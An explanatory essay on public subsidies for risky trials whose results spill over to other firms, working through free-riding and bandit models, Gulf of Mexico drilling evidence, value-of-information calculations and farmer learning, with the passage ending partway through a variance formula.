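# Pigouvian Subsidies and Public Cost-Sharing for Informative Risky Trials

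## Why firms run too few informative trials

Governments often share the cost of risky trials that private firms run. A trial is a costly action with an uncertain result that reveals whether something works or is safe. Examples include drilling an exploratory oil well, giving a new compound to patients, building the first energy plant of its kind, and testing whether a new AI model is safe. Whoever runs the trial bears the cost, but other people often learn the result and can use it. For example, when one company drills a well, the owner of a neighbouring lease can better estimate whether its own lease contains oil. Economists call the value of the result to these other people an informational spillover.

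Nobody pays a firm for this spillover, so the firm has no commercial reason to count it and may turn down a trial that would be well worth running for society as a whole. It may also hold back a trial that would pay for itself and free-ride on information, waiting to learn from others' trials at no cost. The textbook remedy is a Pigouvian subsidy, a payment equal to the benefit that an action gives to others, so that the actor takes that benefit into account.

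Drug companies appear to use each other's trial results. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied how companies respond when a competitor's drug fails. They are more likely to drop a project that uses similar technology to the failed drug than one aimed at a similar market, according to MIT Sloan's *How can companies learn from competitors' R&D failures?*, which describes an earlier version of the work. This suggests that they learn from the failure, because a shared technology's failure is bad news about their own drug, whereas a rival's exit from a shared market is, if anything, good news for the remaining firms. Successes also influence later drug development. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, linked drug candidates to later, molecularly similar drugs and found that novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones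 to inspire further successful drugs.

### Pigou and Arrow

The idea of paying for such benefits goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*. Pigou compared an investor's return on an extra unit of investment with society's return. Investors consider only their own return, so they invest too little when it is lower than society's. His examples include householders' door lamps, which also light the street. He called scientific research and the improvement of industrial processes the most important case, since inventors often can neither patent an improvement nor keep it secret, and the gain soon passes to the public in lower prices. He argued that the state could close the gap with "bounties" where the private return is too low and taxes where it is too high. The bounties he listed include grants for research and experiment in agricultural science under Britain's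 Development Act of 1909, which come very close to a subsidy for trials.

Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why knowledge is hard to charge for. Passing information on costs very little, so any buyer can reproduce it and undercut the seller. Patents only partly solve this, because a firm that uses knowledge reveals some of it, and employees who change jobs take it with them. Arrow imagined a series of tests showing that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who then uses the metal for that reason should pay the tester, and so should an inventor who examines chemically related metals because of the result. No workable patent law could collect all these payments. Buyers also cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay.

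Arrow concluded that private firms would underinvest in research because it is risky, because they capture only part of its value, and because a finding costs the same to produce however many people use it. He expected the shortfall to be worse for more basic research. He also saw that a firm that does capture a finding's full value does so by restricting its use, which is also wasteful. In principle, a subsidy can avoid this trade-off by rewarding the firm for producing the result while leaving everyone free to use it. Besanko, Tong and Wu (2017), in *Subsidizing Research Programs with "If" and "When" Uncertainty*, still base the economic case for research subsidies on market imperfections such as limited capture of value and free-riding.

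### A trial that pays for nobody alone

Suppose two firms, A and B, have an interest in the same new technology. A trial costs 10 and shows for certain whether the technology works. Neither firm can use it until a trial has shown that it works. If it does, each firm gains 25, whichever of them ran the trial. The firms sell in different markets, so neither gains at the other's expense, and both see the result immediately.

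Suppose the chance of success is 0.3. The trial is then worth 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 to firm A, which is less than its cost of 10, so A would lose 2.5 on average and does not run it. Firm B does not run it for the same reason. Yet the result is worth 15 to the two firms together, so if either ran the trial, the pair would come out 5 ahead on average.

When A runs the trial, B gains 7.5. This external benefit is the Pigouvian subsidy. If a public payer gives A that amount, A nets 7.5 + 7.5 − 10 = 5, which equals the net gain to the pair. But a payment of 2.5 makes A indifferent, and anything above that is enough for it to run the trial. The other 5 only makes A richer.

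The main reason to pay the full 7.5 is that the payer seldom knows the firm's costs. A firm offered 7.5 will run the trial whenever its cost is below 15, which is precisely when the trial is worth running for the two firms together. An offer of 2.5 works only up to a cost of 10. If the true cost were 12, the trial would still produce a net gain of 3, but a firm offered 2.5 would not run it. The smallest sufficient payment therefore suits a payer who knows the firm's costs, but a payer who doesn't know them risks offering too little. Public money also has costs of its own, so any formula for the rate has to weigh them against this risk.

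### A trial that everyone hopes someone else will run

If the chance of success rises to 0.6, the trial is worth 15 to each firm. Either firm would gain 5 by running it alone, so neither needs a subsidy to make it profitable. But each would gain 15 if the other ran it instead.

| | B runs the trial | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs the trial** | A gains 5, B gains 5 | A gains 5, B gains 15 |
| **A waits** | A gains 15, B gains 5 | Both gain 0 |

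A should wait if it is sure that B will run the trial, and run the trial itself if it is sure that B will not. The payoffs don't determine which firm should run it. Suppose that the firms choose once, at the same time and without talking. In the only equilibrium where both firms follow the same strategy, each runs the trial with probability one third, because waiting is then worth 1/3 × 15 = 5, the same as running it. Both firms wait with probability 4/9, and with probability 1/9 both pay to run the same trial. On average they make 10 between them, half of the 20 they would make if exactly one of them ran it.

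Adding firms makes the problem worse. With ten firms in the same position instead of two, the same calculation raises the probability that nobody runs the trial from 44 per cent to about 64 per cent, although the result is now worth 150 in total and the trial still costs 10. Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, found a related result for firms that learn from one another's decisions to invest rather than from trial results: beyond some point, extra firms only increased the number that delayed.

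Real firms can postpone a trial and reconsider it later, so much of the loss takes the form of delay. In *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (1996), Hendricks and Porter modelled two neighbouring oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico with different owners, where a well on one lease gives information about the other. Each owner has five years to start exploring before the lease returns to the government, and a well takes about three months to drill. When drilling is not worth its cost to either owner alone, neither drills, even in cases where a single owner of both leases would drill one to learn about the other. When drilling is worthwhile but waiting is better, each owner waits for the other to drill, and if neither does so before the end, "each firm waits in vain". Using rough figures for the Gulf, Hendricks and Porter estimated that each owner would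 drill in a given quarter with a probability of only about 5 per cent, which leaves a 15 per cent chance that neither lease is drilled before the final quarter. *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* examines the same choice between drilling now and waiting to learn from competitors in the British part of the North Sea.

The owners of 24.3 per cent of the 2,255 Gulf leases in Hendricks and Porter's data never explored them. That figure alone does not prove that anything went wrong, because an owner who sees neighbours drill dry holes is often right to give up. Hendricks and Porter judged the decisions to abandon leases to be rational.

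The two failures call for different remedies. Firm A needs a payment to run the trial when the chance of success is 0.3, but at 0.6 it would run the trial unpaid if it were convinced that B would not. If A instead expects B to run the trial, it takes a payment of 10 to make running it as attractive to A as waiting, and that payment is pointless because B was going to run the trial anyway. The smallest payment that changes a firm's decision therefore depends on what the firm expects the others to do, as well as on its costs.

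### Why the firms do not settle it themselves

In both cases the firms could agree to split the cost, paying 5 each. Each would expect to gain 2.5 if the chance of success is 0.3, and 10 if it is 0.6. Two firms that trust each other may well do this. Hendricks and Kovenock (1989) showed in *Asymmetric Information, Information Externalities, and Efficiency* that bargaining can correct under-drilling if the firms have clear property rights over the information.

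Oil companies had legal ways to cooperate but often did not use them for exploration. Hendricks and Porter suggest several reasons. Companies interpret the same seismic data differently, so they disagree about what each one's share should be. To coordinate, they would have to reveal their interpretations, which might lose them an advantage in the next auction. Each prospective partner is also tempted to let the other gather the information. Agreements to share the revenue from a common pool of oil covered only 383 of the 2,255 leases and did not extend to the wider areas in which one firm's well is informative about another's prospects. Oil leases are a favourable case for cooperation because the neighbours are few and easy to identify. By contrast, the users of a drug-trial result may include firms that do not yet exist, and Pigou pointed out that a contract between two parties cannot correct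 for benefits to people outside it.

### What a second trial adds

In the example, one trial settles the question. If A has run it, an identical trial by B costs another 10 and reveals nothing new, so it has no value to either firm. Suppose a payer offers 15 to anyone who runs a trial, because a trial with a 0.6 chance of success is worth 15 to the other firm. Each firm then earns 20 by running the trial and at most 15 by waiting, so both run it. The payer spends 30, and the firms spend 20 to learn what they could have learned for 10. Any payment therefore has to follow a trial's marginal value, which is what the trial adds to what people already know. Here, that means subsidizing only one trial.

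Exact duplicates are rare. In the Gulf model, a dry hole on one lease lowers the owner's hopes for the lease next door but does not end them, so a second well is worth less than the first but still has some value. Hendricks and Kovenock found that firms could drill too much as well as too little. Firms tended to drill too much where they believed an area held a lot of oil, and bargaining did not prevent this because they had reason to keep what they knew to themselves.

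All of this assumes that others can see the result. If B cannot see A's result, A's trial does B little good, and B's own trial no longer duplicates anything B knows. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) treats information as a public good on the assumption that each player can learn from the others' experiments. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), two players take turns and see each other's experiments but not the outcomes, and the usual shortage of experiments disappears. There may even be too many, because a player can keep experimenting to make the other believe that it has had a success. This is a weak argument for secrecy, since each player has to guess what the other has found out. But a payer who subsidises a trial for its spillover needs the result to be made public.

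### The payer's tasks

Arrow left any public payer with the problems of how much to spend and how to ensure that recipients spend it efficiently. In practice, the payer first checks that firms are running too few trials, estimates what others would learn from one more, and uses that estimate to set the subsidy rate. It then chooses a form of payment and tries to screen out trials that firms would have run without help. Once a trial is over, the payer has to get the result to the people who can use it, and it should stop paying when another trial would add less value than it costs.

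## Checking that trials are under-supplied

Trials are under-supplied if firms stop earlier, or move more slowly, than they would if they counted each other's gains. A payer should check for this, because firms that learn from each other sometimes run enough trials or too many. Abandoned projects, like the undrilled Gulf leases, neither prove a shortage nor rule one out. Economists have mostly studied this question with a gambling problem called the two-armed bandit.

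### Free-riding and encouragement

In a two-armed bandit, a gambler repeatedly chooses between a slot machine with a known average payoff and one with an unknown payoff. Playing the unknown machine means giving up the known payoff, but it is the only way to find out which machine is better. For a firm, the known machine is its existing business, and each play of the unknown machine is a trial. Bolton and Harris modeled several players facing the same problem. What one player learns is a public good, because all the players can use it, so each is tempted to free-ride by leaving the trials to others.

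Bolton and Harris also found an opposing force, which they called the encouragement effect. If a firm runs a trial today and gets a good result, other firms become more hopeful and run their own trials sooner. The first firm can then learn from those trials, which gives it a reason to run more trials now.

*Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2010) gives two conditions for the encouragement effect to keep a firm running trials past the point where it would stop if it were alone. The firm's trial must make the others more likely to return to running trials, and their later trials must be worth something to it. If a single good result settles the question, the firm has nothing left to learn from the others and the effect disappears. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2021) shows for a broad class of these models that, even where the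 effect exists, it doesn't fully make up for free-riding when firms respond only to their current beliefs.

### Where a lone firm, rivals and partners stop

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, built a version simple enough to solve exactly. At every moment, each firm chooses between a safe activity that earns s per second and a risky one. If the risky activity is good, it pays a lump sum at random moments, λ times per second on average, and earns an average of g per second, which is more than s. If it is bad, it pays nothing. The risky activity is good for all the firms or bad for all of them, and every firm sees the others' results.

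One success therefore proves to all the firms that the risky activity is good, and they all switch to it permanently. Until a success arrives, their belief that it is good falls. After the firms have spent a combined time T on trials without a success, the odds that it is good are e^(−λT) times their initial value.

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) used this model for an experiment in *Bandits in the lab*. The safe option pays 10 per second. The risky option is good with probability 0.5, and a good one succeeds once every 100 seconds and pays 25 per second, both on average. The game ends at a random moment, after 120 seconds on average. If the players spend a combined 100 seconds on trials without a success, their belief that the risky option is good falls from 0.5 to about 0.27.

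Suppose the belief has fallen to 0.2. One more second of trials earns 0.2 × 25 = 5 on average instead of a certain 10, so the player gives up 5. The chance of a success in that second is 0.2 × 1/100 = 0.002. A success would let the player earn an extra 15 per second for the rest of the game, which lasts another 120 seconds on average, so it is worth 1,800. The extra second is worth 0.002 × 1,800 = 3.6 to the player who runs the trial, which is less than the 5 given up. But a success would be worth another 1,800 to a partner, so the second is worth 7.2 to the pair. The partner's 3.6 is the informational spillover, and because of it a pair that shares its gains continues when a lone player stops.

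The belief at which the gain only just covers the cost is the abandonment threshold, the probability of success below which a firm stops running trials. For n firms that act for their joint benefit, and a discount rate r (1/120 in this game), Keller and colleagues' solution is

threshold = rs / [(r + nλ)(g − s) + rs].

With n = 1, the formula gives the threshold of a firm on its own. The threshold falls as n rises, because more firms gain from a success.

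Each firm ignores the gains its trials bring to rivals. Keller and colleagues found that rivals experiment too little in every equilibrium where their choices depend only on the current belief. If rivals swap roles only a limited number of times, they all stop at the same threshold as a lone firm, however many of them there are. Adding rivals then raises the social value of a trial without adding any trials.

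| | Belief at which trials stop | Failed trials before stopping, all players together | Expected payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player alone | 0.233 | 119 seconds | 1,621 |
| Two rivals | 0.233 | 119 seconds | 1,688 to 1,691 |
| Two partners | 0.164 | 163 seconds | 1,715 |
| Three rivals | 0.233 | 119 seconds | 1,714 to 1,721 |
| Three partners | 0.127 | 193 seconds | 1,775 |

The payoffs come from Hoelzemann and Klein. They report lower thresholds for partners, 0.103 for two and 0.054 for three, but these do not follow from the formula they give. The table uses the formula because it agrees with their payoffs.

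Rivals also slow down before they stop. When the belief is between 0.233 and about 0.34, at least one of two rivals is waiting at any moment. One rival cannot always run the trials while the other always waits. The waiting rival gets the information free and so does better, and in this model a player who expects to do better is more willing to run trials. The waiting rival would therefore want trials to continue for longer than the one running them would. Rivals take turns instead, and they do better when they share the burden more equally. In Keller and colleagues' model, rivals who swap roles infinitely often can collect nearly the efficient amount of information, though too slowly. Hörner and colleagues regard those equilibria as an artifact of continuous time, with no equivalent when firms make decisions at intervals.

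With two players, a payer could therefore face four situations. Above a belief of about 0.36, both players run trials whatever the other does. Between 0.36 and 0.233, trials go ahead but mostly too slowly. Between 0.233 and 0.164, neither player runs trials, although the pair would gain from them. Below 0.164, a trial is not worth its cost even to the pair, and a payer should not fund it. The last two situations look the same from outside, because nobody runs trials in either.

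A shortage of trials can also be too small to justify the cost of running a subsidy programme. Two rivals get a little over 70 per cent of the extra payoff that two partners get from learning together, and three rivals get between 61 and 65 per cent. In this example, each of two rivals loses less than 2 per cent of the total payoff to free-riding.

### When the gap shrinks or reverses

Rivals who can watch each other's conduct may do better than the table shows. In Hörner and colleagues' model, firms sustain cooperation by threatening to stop their own trials if any firm stops. A firm that stops would then lose the information from everyone's trials, so it weighs all that information against the cost of its own trial, as a planner would. The threat works fully when results arrive gradually and each one shifts beliefs a little.

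It works less well when a single success is very informative, and it fails after a success that settles the question, because every firm then wants to use the technology whatever the others did. In the exponential model, rivals can at best run trials at full speed down to the threshold at which a lone firm would stop. This removes the delay, but firms still stop too early. With two players, it raises the payoff to 1,699. These results also require firms to react to each other quickly. Industries with a few firms that watch each other closely may therefore need less help with delay than with the last, doubtful trials.

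Private results can remove the shortage altogether. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, worked out how far this can go with two players. If results were public, the players would run the same number of failed trials in every equilibrium as a lone player would. With private results, they never run fewer than that. When players don't randomise and hold sensible beliefs about why the other stops, the equilibrium number lies between two below the joint optimum and twice the optimum. The total can come close to the upper limit because each player can end up running almost as many trials as the two should run between them. With more players, the upper limit would rise in proportion to their number.

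An earlier version of this work, *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, set the minimum number of trials equal to the optimum, and the 2026 revision lowered it by two. That difference matters little when the optimum is large, but it does matter when the optimum is three or four trials. Such equilibria also don't exist for some starting beliefs, especially when players are very patient. In those cases the players have to randomise, and the limits don't apply. Players in the model also can't tell each other about a success, as real firms sometimes can.

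Optimism can also lead to too many trials instead of too few. In Hendricks and Kovenock's oil model, firms tend to drill too little when they expect little oil, not when they are optimistic. This matters for subsidies because optimistic firms are also likely to be the keenest applicants.

Firms racing for a single prize can also run too many trials. Suppose firms A and B face the same trial as before, which costs 10 and works with probability 0.6, but proving the technology now earns a patent worth 50. If both run the trial, each has an equal chance of getting the patent. If B runs the trial, A can expect 0.5 × 0.6 × 50 = 15 from running it too, which is more than the cost. Both run it, and they spend 20 to learn what one trial would have shown for 10. A subsidy would make this worse. Many industries have both spillovers and a race, so whether they run too few trials depends on the balance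 between the two. Hörner and colleagues note that in a research model by Besanko and Wu, which includes learning and competition in the product market, firms have an incentive to free-ride when the overall effect of one firm's research on the others is positive.

### Evidence from the laboratory

Hoelzemann and Klein tested the exponential model in 2017 on 100 people from a Sydney university's subject pool. Participants played in groups of two or three and could see their partners' choices and earnings. In half of the groups, the risky option was either good for everyone or bad for everyone, so players could learn from their partners' results. In the other half, the computer drew each player's option separately, so partners' results were uninformative. Each group played six games, with the same pre-set random events in both conditions.

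Before a success, players with informative partners spent less time on the risky option than other players did (59 against 82 per cent in pairs, and 54 against 84 per cent in groups of three). Free-riding need not explain all of this, because someone who sees a partner fail should also lose hope faster. Hoelzemann and Klein therefore looked separately at the range of beliefs in which a lone player should continue but some players in a group should wait. In that range, players with informative partners chose the risky option 51 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for the others, in groups of both sizes. They also took turns. In pairs with informative partners, exactly one player was running trials for 63 per cent of the time before the first success, compared with 20 per cent in pairs whose members had nothing to learn from each other.

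Players with nobody to learn from should have chosen the risky option all the time, but they did so only 78 per cent of the time. Free-riding cannot explain this shortfall. A payer who compares the actual number of trials with the theoretical optimum will therefore blame free-riding for some shortfalls that have other causes. The groups without informative partners are a better benchmark.

Other results fit the theory less well. Players with informative partners held back even at high beliefs, where running trials was the best choice whatever the partner did (68 against 90 per cent in pairs). At beliefs below 0.233, where rivals should stop, pairs still chose the risky option about half the time, but only two of the six games lasted long enough to test this. The experiment is good evidence that people wait for each other, but it does not confirm that they stop at the lone player's threshold.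 The players were young people who earned about 24 Australian dollars each, and firms with millions at stake may calculate more carefully.

### Evidence from the Gulf of Mexico

Oil leases offer a test with real money. Hendricks and Porter divided the five-year term of each Gulf lease into 20 quarters and calculated the share of undrilled leases that had their first well in each quarter. This share fell over most of the term and then rose sharply in the last few quarters. We would expect this pattern if owners with excellent prospects drill at once, while most others wait for a neighbour's result until the deadline forces a decision.

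The pattern was essentially the same in areas with up to 10 leases, 11 to 20, and more than 20, although cooperating owners could have finished sooner in areas with few leases, where there is less to coordinate. Hendricks and Porter took this as strong evidence that the owners were not cooperating.

Their other results suggest that owners were learning while they waited. Early in the term, owners who had bid more for a lease were more likely to drill it. As time passed, bids became a weaker predictor of drilling and the results of nearby wells mattered more. They also found some evidence of less delay where the leases in an area were unevenly divided among firms, which fits the free-riding explanation because a firm with most of the leases keeps more of the benefit of its own wells. These patterns don't measure how much money the delay cost. Estimating that requires a model of what the firms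 would have done if they had cooperated, as in the estimate for the British North Sea discussed later with the evidence on oil and minerals.

Lin's *Do Firms Interact Strategically?* (2010) estimated such a model for the Gulf and found less support for the free-riding account. Lin picked 87 isolated pairs of neighbouring leases that the government had sold to different firms on the same day. In the model, each owner decides every year whether to explore and, after exploring, whether to start production. The neighbour's decisions can raise or lower the owner's profit.

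On leases of 5,000 acres or more, which made up 63 per cent of the sample, a neighbour's exploration had almost no effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of $0.10 million to a gain of $0.02 million, while leases that went into production had average revenues of about $49 million. On smaller leases, the effects were large but mostly negative. *Strategic Decision-Making with Information and Extraction Externalities* (Lin Lawell, 2013) reported that a neighbour's exploration cut profits by about $26 million and that its move into production raised them by about $3.5 million. The 2010 draft of the paper put the loss from exploration at $10 million to $12 million, so the size of that loss is uncertain.

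Lin attributed the loss to competition for oil. Neighbouring leases are more likely to sit above the same pool when they are small, and one owner's pumping then leaves less oil for the other. Lin concluded that on large leases the gain from a neighbour's information and the loss from its competition cancel out. Owners can therefore learn a good deal from each other without creating a net gain that a payer would need to reward.

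Two details in Lin's draft complicate this. Owners who explored leases under 3,000 acres did so 2.4 years after the sale on average, compared with 1.0 year for leases of 5,000 acres or more, although a race for a shared pool should make owners of small leases explore sooner. In Lin's simulation, a single owner of both leases would also explore and produce from every lease, which puts the loss from separate ownership at around $20 million per lease. That result is hard to accept because only about half of the explored leases in Hendricks and Porter's data were commercially viable.

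### Signs to look for

Before paying for trials, a payer can check whether other firms can see the results in time to act on them. If results are secret, there may already be too many trials. A subsidy for spillovers requires publication, but publication gives other firms a reason to wait. Published results can also displace trials that firms would have run themselves, which affects how many trials the subsidy adds.

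Firms' prospects also have to be correlated, so that one firm's result changes what another should expect. In the Gulf, this can be measured directly from the geology. Between 57 and 67 per cent of fields there extended under more than one lease, according to figures Lin obtained from the regulator. In other industries, a payer can check whether firms change their plans after a rival's result, as drug companies do when a competitor's similar drug fails. It should also check how firms earn money from a success. The spillover is likely to dominate if each firm can use the result in its own market, but more trials may mean more duplication if firms are pursuing the same patent or pool of oil.

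Delay is harder to interpret. A firm may postpone a trial because its prospects are poor, because prices may improve, or because it expects to learn from someone else. Only the last is free-riding. A payer can distinguish it from the other two by comparing firms that have neighbours to learn from with similar firms that don't, much as Hoelzemann and Klein did in the laboratory. The comparison is most useful when the chance of success is moderate, because firms with excellent prospects go ahead anyway.

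A rush of trials just before a deadline is the most visible sign, but it can have other causes. In *Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development*, Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis found that firms in the Louisiana shale boom also drilled many of their wells just before their leases expired. Royalties, paid to the owner of the mineral rights, act as a tax on revenue and delay drilling even when there is no neighbour to learn from. Herrnstadt and colleagues estimated that a deadline can raise the total gain by counteracting this delay. A payer who sees a rush can check whether it also happens in areas where one firm holds all the leases. If it does, the deadline or the royalty is the more likely cause.

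## Measuring what others learn from a trial

A payer with good reason to think that firms run too few trials still has to estimate how much other people would gain from one more. The usual tool is value-of-information analysis. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a result instead of before, so a result is valuable only to people who might act differently because of it. A firm that would adopt a technology regardless of the result gains nothing from the trial.

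The analysis has four steps:

1. List the people and firms who could act on the result.
2. Work out what each of them would do without it.
3. Work out how each possible result would change that decision.
4. Multiply the gain from each changed decision by the chance of the result that causes it, and add up the products.

The total for everyone except the firm that runs the trial is the informational spillover.

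### Ten firms and one trial

Suppose ten firms are considering the same new technology, which works either for all of them or for none. They all put the chance that it works at 0.3. A firm that adopts it gains 40 if it works and loses 20 if it doesn't. As in the two-firm example, the firms sell in different markets. A trial costs 50.

Without a trial, adopting would bring each firm 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 20 = −2 on average, so no firm adopts and each gets 0. If a trial always gave the right answer, the firms would adopt only when the technology works, and each would gain 0.3 × 40 = 12 on average, which is the most any trial can be worth to a firm.

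Real trials sometimes give wrong results. Suppose this one passes 80 per cent of technologies that work and 10 per cent of those that don't.

| | Chance | What each firm does | Gain or loss | Chance × gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, and the trial passes it | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | Adopts | +40 | +9.6 |
| Doesn't work, but the trial passes it | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | Adopts | −20 | −1.4 |
| Works, but the trial rejects it | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | Does nothing | 0 | 0 |
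| Doesn't work, and the trial rejects it | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

After a pass, the chance that the technology works rises to 0.24/0.31, or 0.77, and adopting is worth about 26.5 on average. After a rejection, the chance falls to 0.06/0.69, or 0.09, and the firms do not adopt. The result is therefore worth 9.6 − 1.4 = 8.2 to each firm. This is 3.8 less than the value of a perfect trial, because the trial sometimes rejects a technology that works and sometimes passes one that doesn't.

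The same calculation works for any yes-or-no decision. If G is the average gain from adopting, given what the firm knows at the time, then

value of the trial = P(pass) × max(0, G after a pass) + P(reject) × max(0, G after a rejection) − max(0, G now).

The trial would cost 50 and bring the ten firms a total gain of 82. But the firm that runs it would pay all 50 and gain only 8.2, so no firm runs it. A Pigouvian subsidy starts from the 73.8 that the other nine firms would gain, although 41.8 would be enough to change one firm's decision.

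The answer depends heavily on what the firms believe beforehand. Adopting breaks even when the chance of success is one third, and the trial is most valuable near that point, where either result can determine whether firms adopt. If the chance were 0.6, every firm would adopt without a trial and gain 16 on average. The trial could then help only by stopping them from adopting after a failure, which would raise the average gain to 18.4. That increase of 2.4 per firm, or 24 in total, is less than half of the trial's cost. If the chance were 0.05, even a pass would leave adoption unprofitable, and the trial would be worth nothing. With these numbers, the trial covers its cost only if the chance of success is between about 0.21 and 0.50. The payer therefore first needs a reasonable estimate of that chance, and it should be wary of relying on the applicant's estimate.

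### When a second trial is worth running

Suppose another firm offers to repeat the trial, and the two trials make their mistakes independently. If the technology passed the first trial and failed the second, the chance that it works would be 0.43. This is still above one third, so the firms would adopt anyway, and a second trial is worth nothing after a pass. It matters only if the technology fails the first trial and passes the second, because the firms then adopt when they otherwise would not have. This adds 0.048 × 40 − 0.063 × 20 = 0.66 per firm, or 6.6 for all ten, against a cost of 50.

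| Identical trials | Value per firm | Added by the last trial, per firm | Added by the last trial, all ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8.20 | 8.20 | 82 |
| Two | 8.86 | 0.66 | 6.6 |
| Three | 10.36 | 1.50 | 15 |
| Perfect information | 12 | | |

The third trial adds more than the second, because three results let the firms go by the majority, which reduces both kinds of mistake, while two leave them no good way to settle a disagreement. The value added by each further trial must eventually shrink, since the total can't exceed 12 per firm, but it doesn't have to shrink at every step. A payer that rejects a second trial because it adds little should therefore check whether two or three more together would add enough. In this example, the second and third trials together add only 21.6 and cost 100.

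A payer can do a quicker check before anyone designs a follow-up trial, by comparing its price with the most it could be worth. After a pass, a further trial could at most save the firms from the 23 per cent chance that the technology doesn't work, which is worth 45 to all ten. After a rejection, it could at most find the working technologies that the first trial missed, which is worth 35. Both are less than 50, so no further trial at that price is worth funding, however accurate it is.

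Assuming that two trials make independent errors can overstate how much the second adds. If both use the same faulty instrument or the same unrepresentative site, the second will repeat the first one's errors and add little. A trial with a different design may therefore add more than a replica.

### Corrections to the first estimate

The figure of 82 assumes that the trial is the only source of evidence, that its result applies equally to everyone, that everyone acts on it at once, and that nobody is worse off because of it. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

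| Change to the example | Value before the trial's cost | Value after the cost of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 32 |
| Another firm is already running an identical trial | 6.6 | −43.4 |
| The result has only an even chance of applying to each of the other nine firms | 42.3 | −7.7 |
| The other nine firms act on it three years late, with a discount rate of 10 per cent a year | 63.6 | 13.6 |
| Each firm takes 15 of its gain of 40 from the other firms | 46 | −4 |
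| The trial does expected harm of 20 to outsiders | 62 | 12 |

Existing evidence includes trials that are still running, because their results will arrive anyway. If a similar result is due in a year, a subsidised trial that produces its result now lets people use it only a year sooner.

Results from one place or product often apply only loosely to another. A firm in the table can't tell whether the result applies to it, so its average gain from adopting after a pass is halfway between 26.5, the gain if the result applies, and −2, the gain if it doesn't. The result is then worth 3.8 to the firm instead of 8.2. Rosenzweig (2010), in *Microeconomic Approaches to Development*, describes Munshi's research on new seed varieties in India in the 1960s and 1970s. The new rice was much more sensitive to local growing conditions than the new wheat, so a neighbour's harvest was a poorer guide for a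 rice grower. As expected, rice growers' adoption decisions followed their neighbours' less closely than wheat growers' did.

Uptake can be slow or incomplete because people who could use a result may never see it. *Technology Lecture 1* (Olken 2008), a set of MIT teaching notes, summarises a fertiliser experiment in Kenya by Duflo, Kremer and Robinson. The researchers set up demonstration plots on some farms, asked the host farmers whom they talked to about agriculture, and invited some of those people to discuss the results. The guests changed their fertiliser use about as much as the hosts did, though the effect faded sooner. The hosts' other neighbours didn't respond. Only 46 per cent of farmers in the area could say what their neighbours had planted.

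People who want a technology may not get it. Emerick (2017), in *The cost of favoritism in network-based markets*, gave a profitable new seed to a random subset of farmers in 82 Indian villages and left them to pass it on. A year later he measured how many other farmers wanted the seed, and found that far fewer had obtained it from a neighbour. The gap was widest for farmers who were most socially distant from the original recipients, which Emerick attributed to favouritism within castes. A payer that counts every farmer in the village as a beneficiary will overestimate the spillover unless it also pays for distribution.

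**Competition.** If firms compete for the same customers, part of what one gains is another's loss, so adding up their separate gains overstates the total. When all ten firms adopt, the 15 that each takes from the others cancels out and only 25 remains. Competition can also pass gains to customers through lower prices, and these belong in the total although they appear in no firm's accounts. The payer should therefore start from the total gain to firms and customers and subtract what the firm running the trial keeps.

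**Harm to others.** A pilot plant may pollute a river, and a drug trial may injure its participants. The payer should subtract the expected cost of such harm from the spillover. In the example, this reduces the base for the subsidy from 73.8 to 53.8. The firm then expects a net gain of 8.2 + 53.8 − 50 = 12, the same as society. If the expected harm were 40 instead of 20, the payment would fall to 33.8 and the firm would rightly decline. The payer should not subtract harm for which the firm already pays compensation, since the firm has already counted it.

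Adoption can also do harm. If each firm that adopts the technology costs outsiders 5, the expected harm is 0.31 × 10 × 5 = 15.5, which arises only because the trial led the firms to adopt. This harm is easy to miss because it occurs after the trial, at other companies' sites.

### Comparing clinical trials

Health research funders can use this analysis to choose between proposed trials, and Britain's National Health Service piloted it in the early 2000s. Doctors and health services make the decisions, and patients get most of the gains. An analyst models the costs and effects of the competing treatments, puts a fixed money value on an extra year of life in good health, and works out how much a better choice would be worth per patient. The analyst then multiplies that value by the number of patients treated each year and the number of years until a newer treatment makes the question obsolete.

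The number of patients often affects a trial's total value more than the size of the benefit per patient does. In an invented example without discounting, one trial costs £2 million and would improve decisions by an average of £50 per patient for 10,000 patients a year over ten years, a total of £5 million. Another costs £0.5 million and is worth £400 per patient, but only 500 patients a year have the condition, so its total over ten years is £2 million. A funder with enough money should run both. A funder on a fixed budget should compare value per pound spent, which is higher for the rarer condition, at £4 against £2.50.

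A funder can first calculate the value of perfect information, which is easier than predicting how an actual trial would perform, and drop any trial that costs more than that. For the remaining trials, it needs to make the same corrections as for the ten firms. An important one is for uptake, because patients gain nothing from a result their doctors don't follow.

### Indian farmers and their neighbours

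The calculations so far assume that people learn from each other's trials, and how much they learn. Some of the best evidence on this comes from farming, where planting a new seed is a small trial that the neighbours can watch. *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others* (Foster and Rosenzweig, 1995) uses a three-year survey of a nationally representative sample of rural Indian households. The survey covered the early years of the Green Revolution, when high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice were spreading.

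In their model, farmers know that the new seed can do well but not how best to grow it, for instance how much fertiliser it needs. The best amount varies randomly from plot to plot around an average that the farmer is trying to learn. Profit falls with the square of the farmer's error, so uncertainty about that average costs money on every plot. Olken's notes give the size of the uncertainty, measured as a variance:

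variance = 1 / (ρ + ρ₀S + ρᵥS̄)

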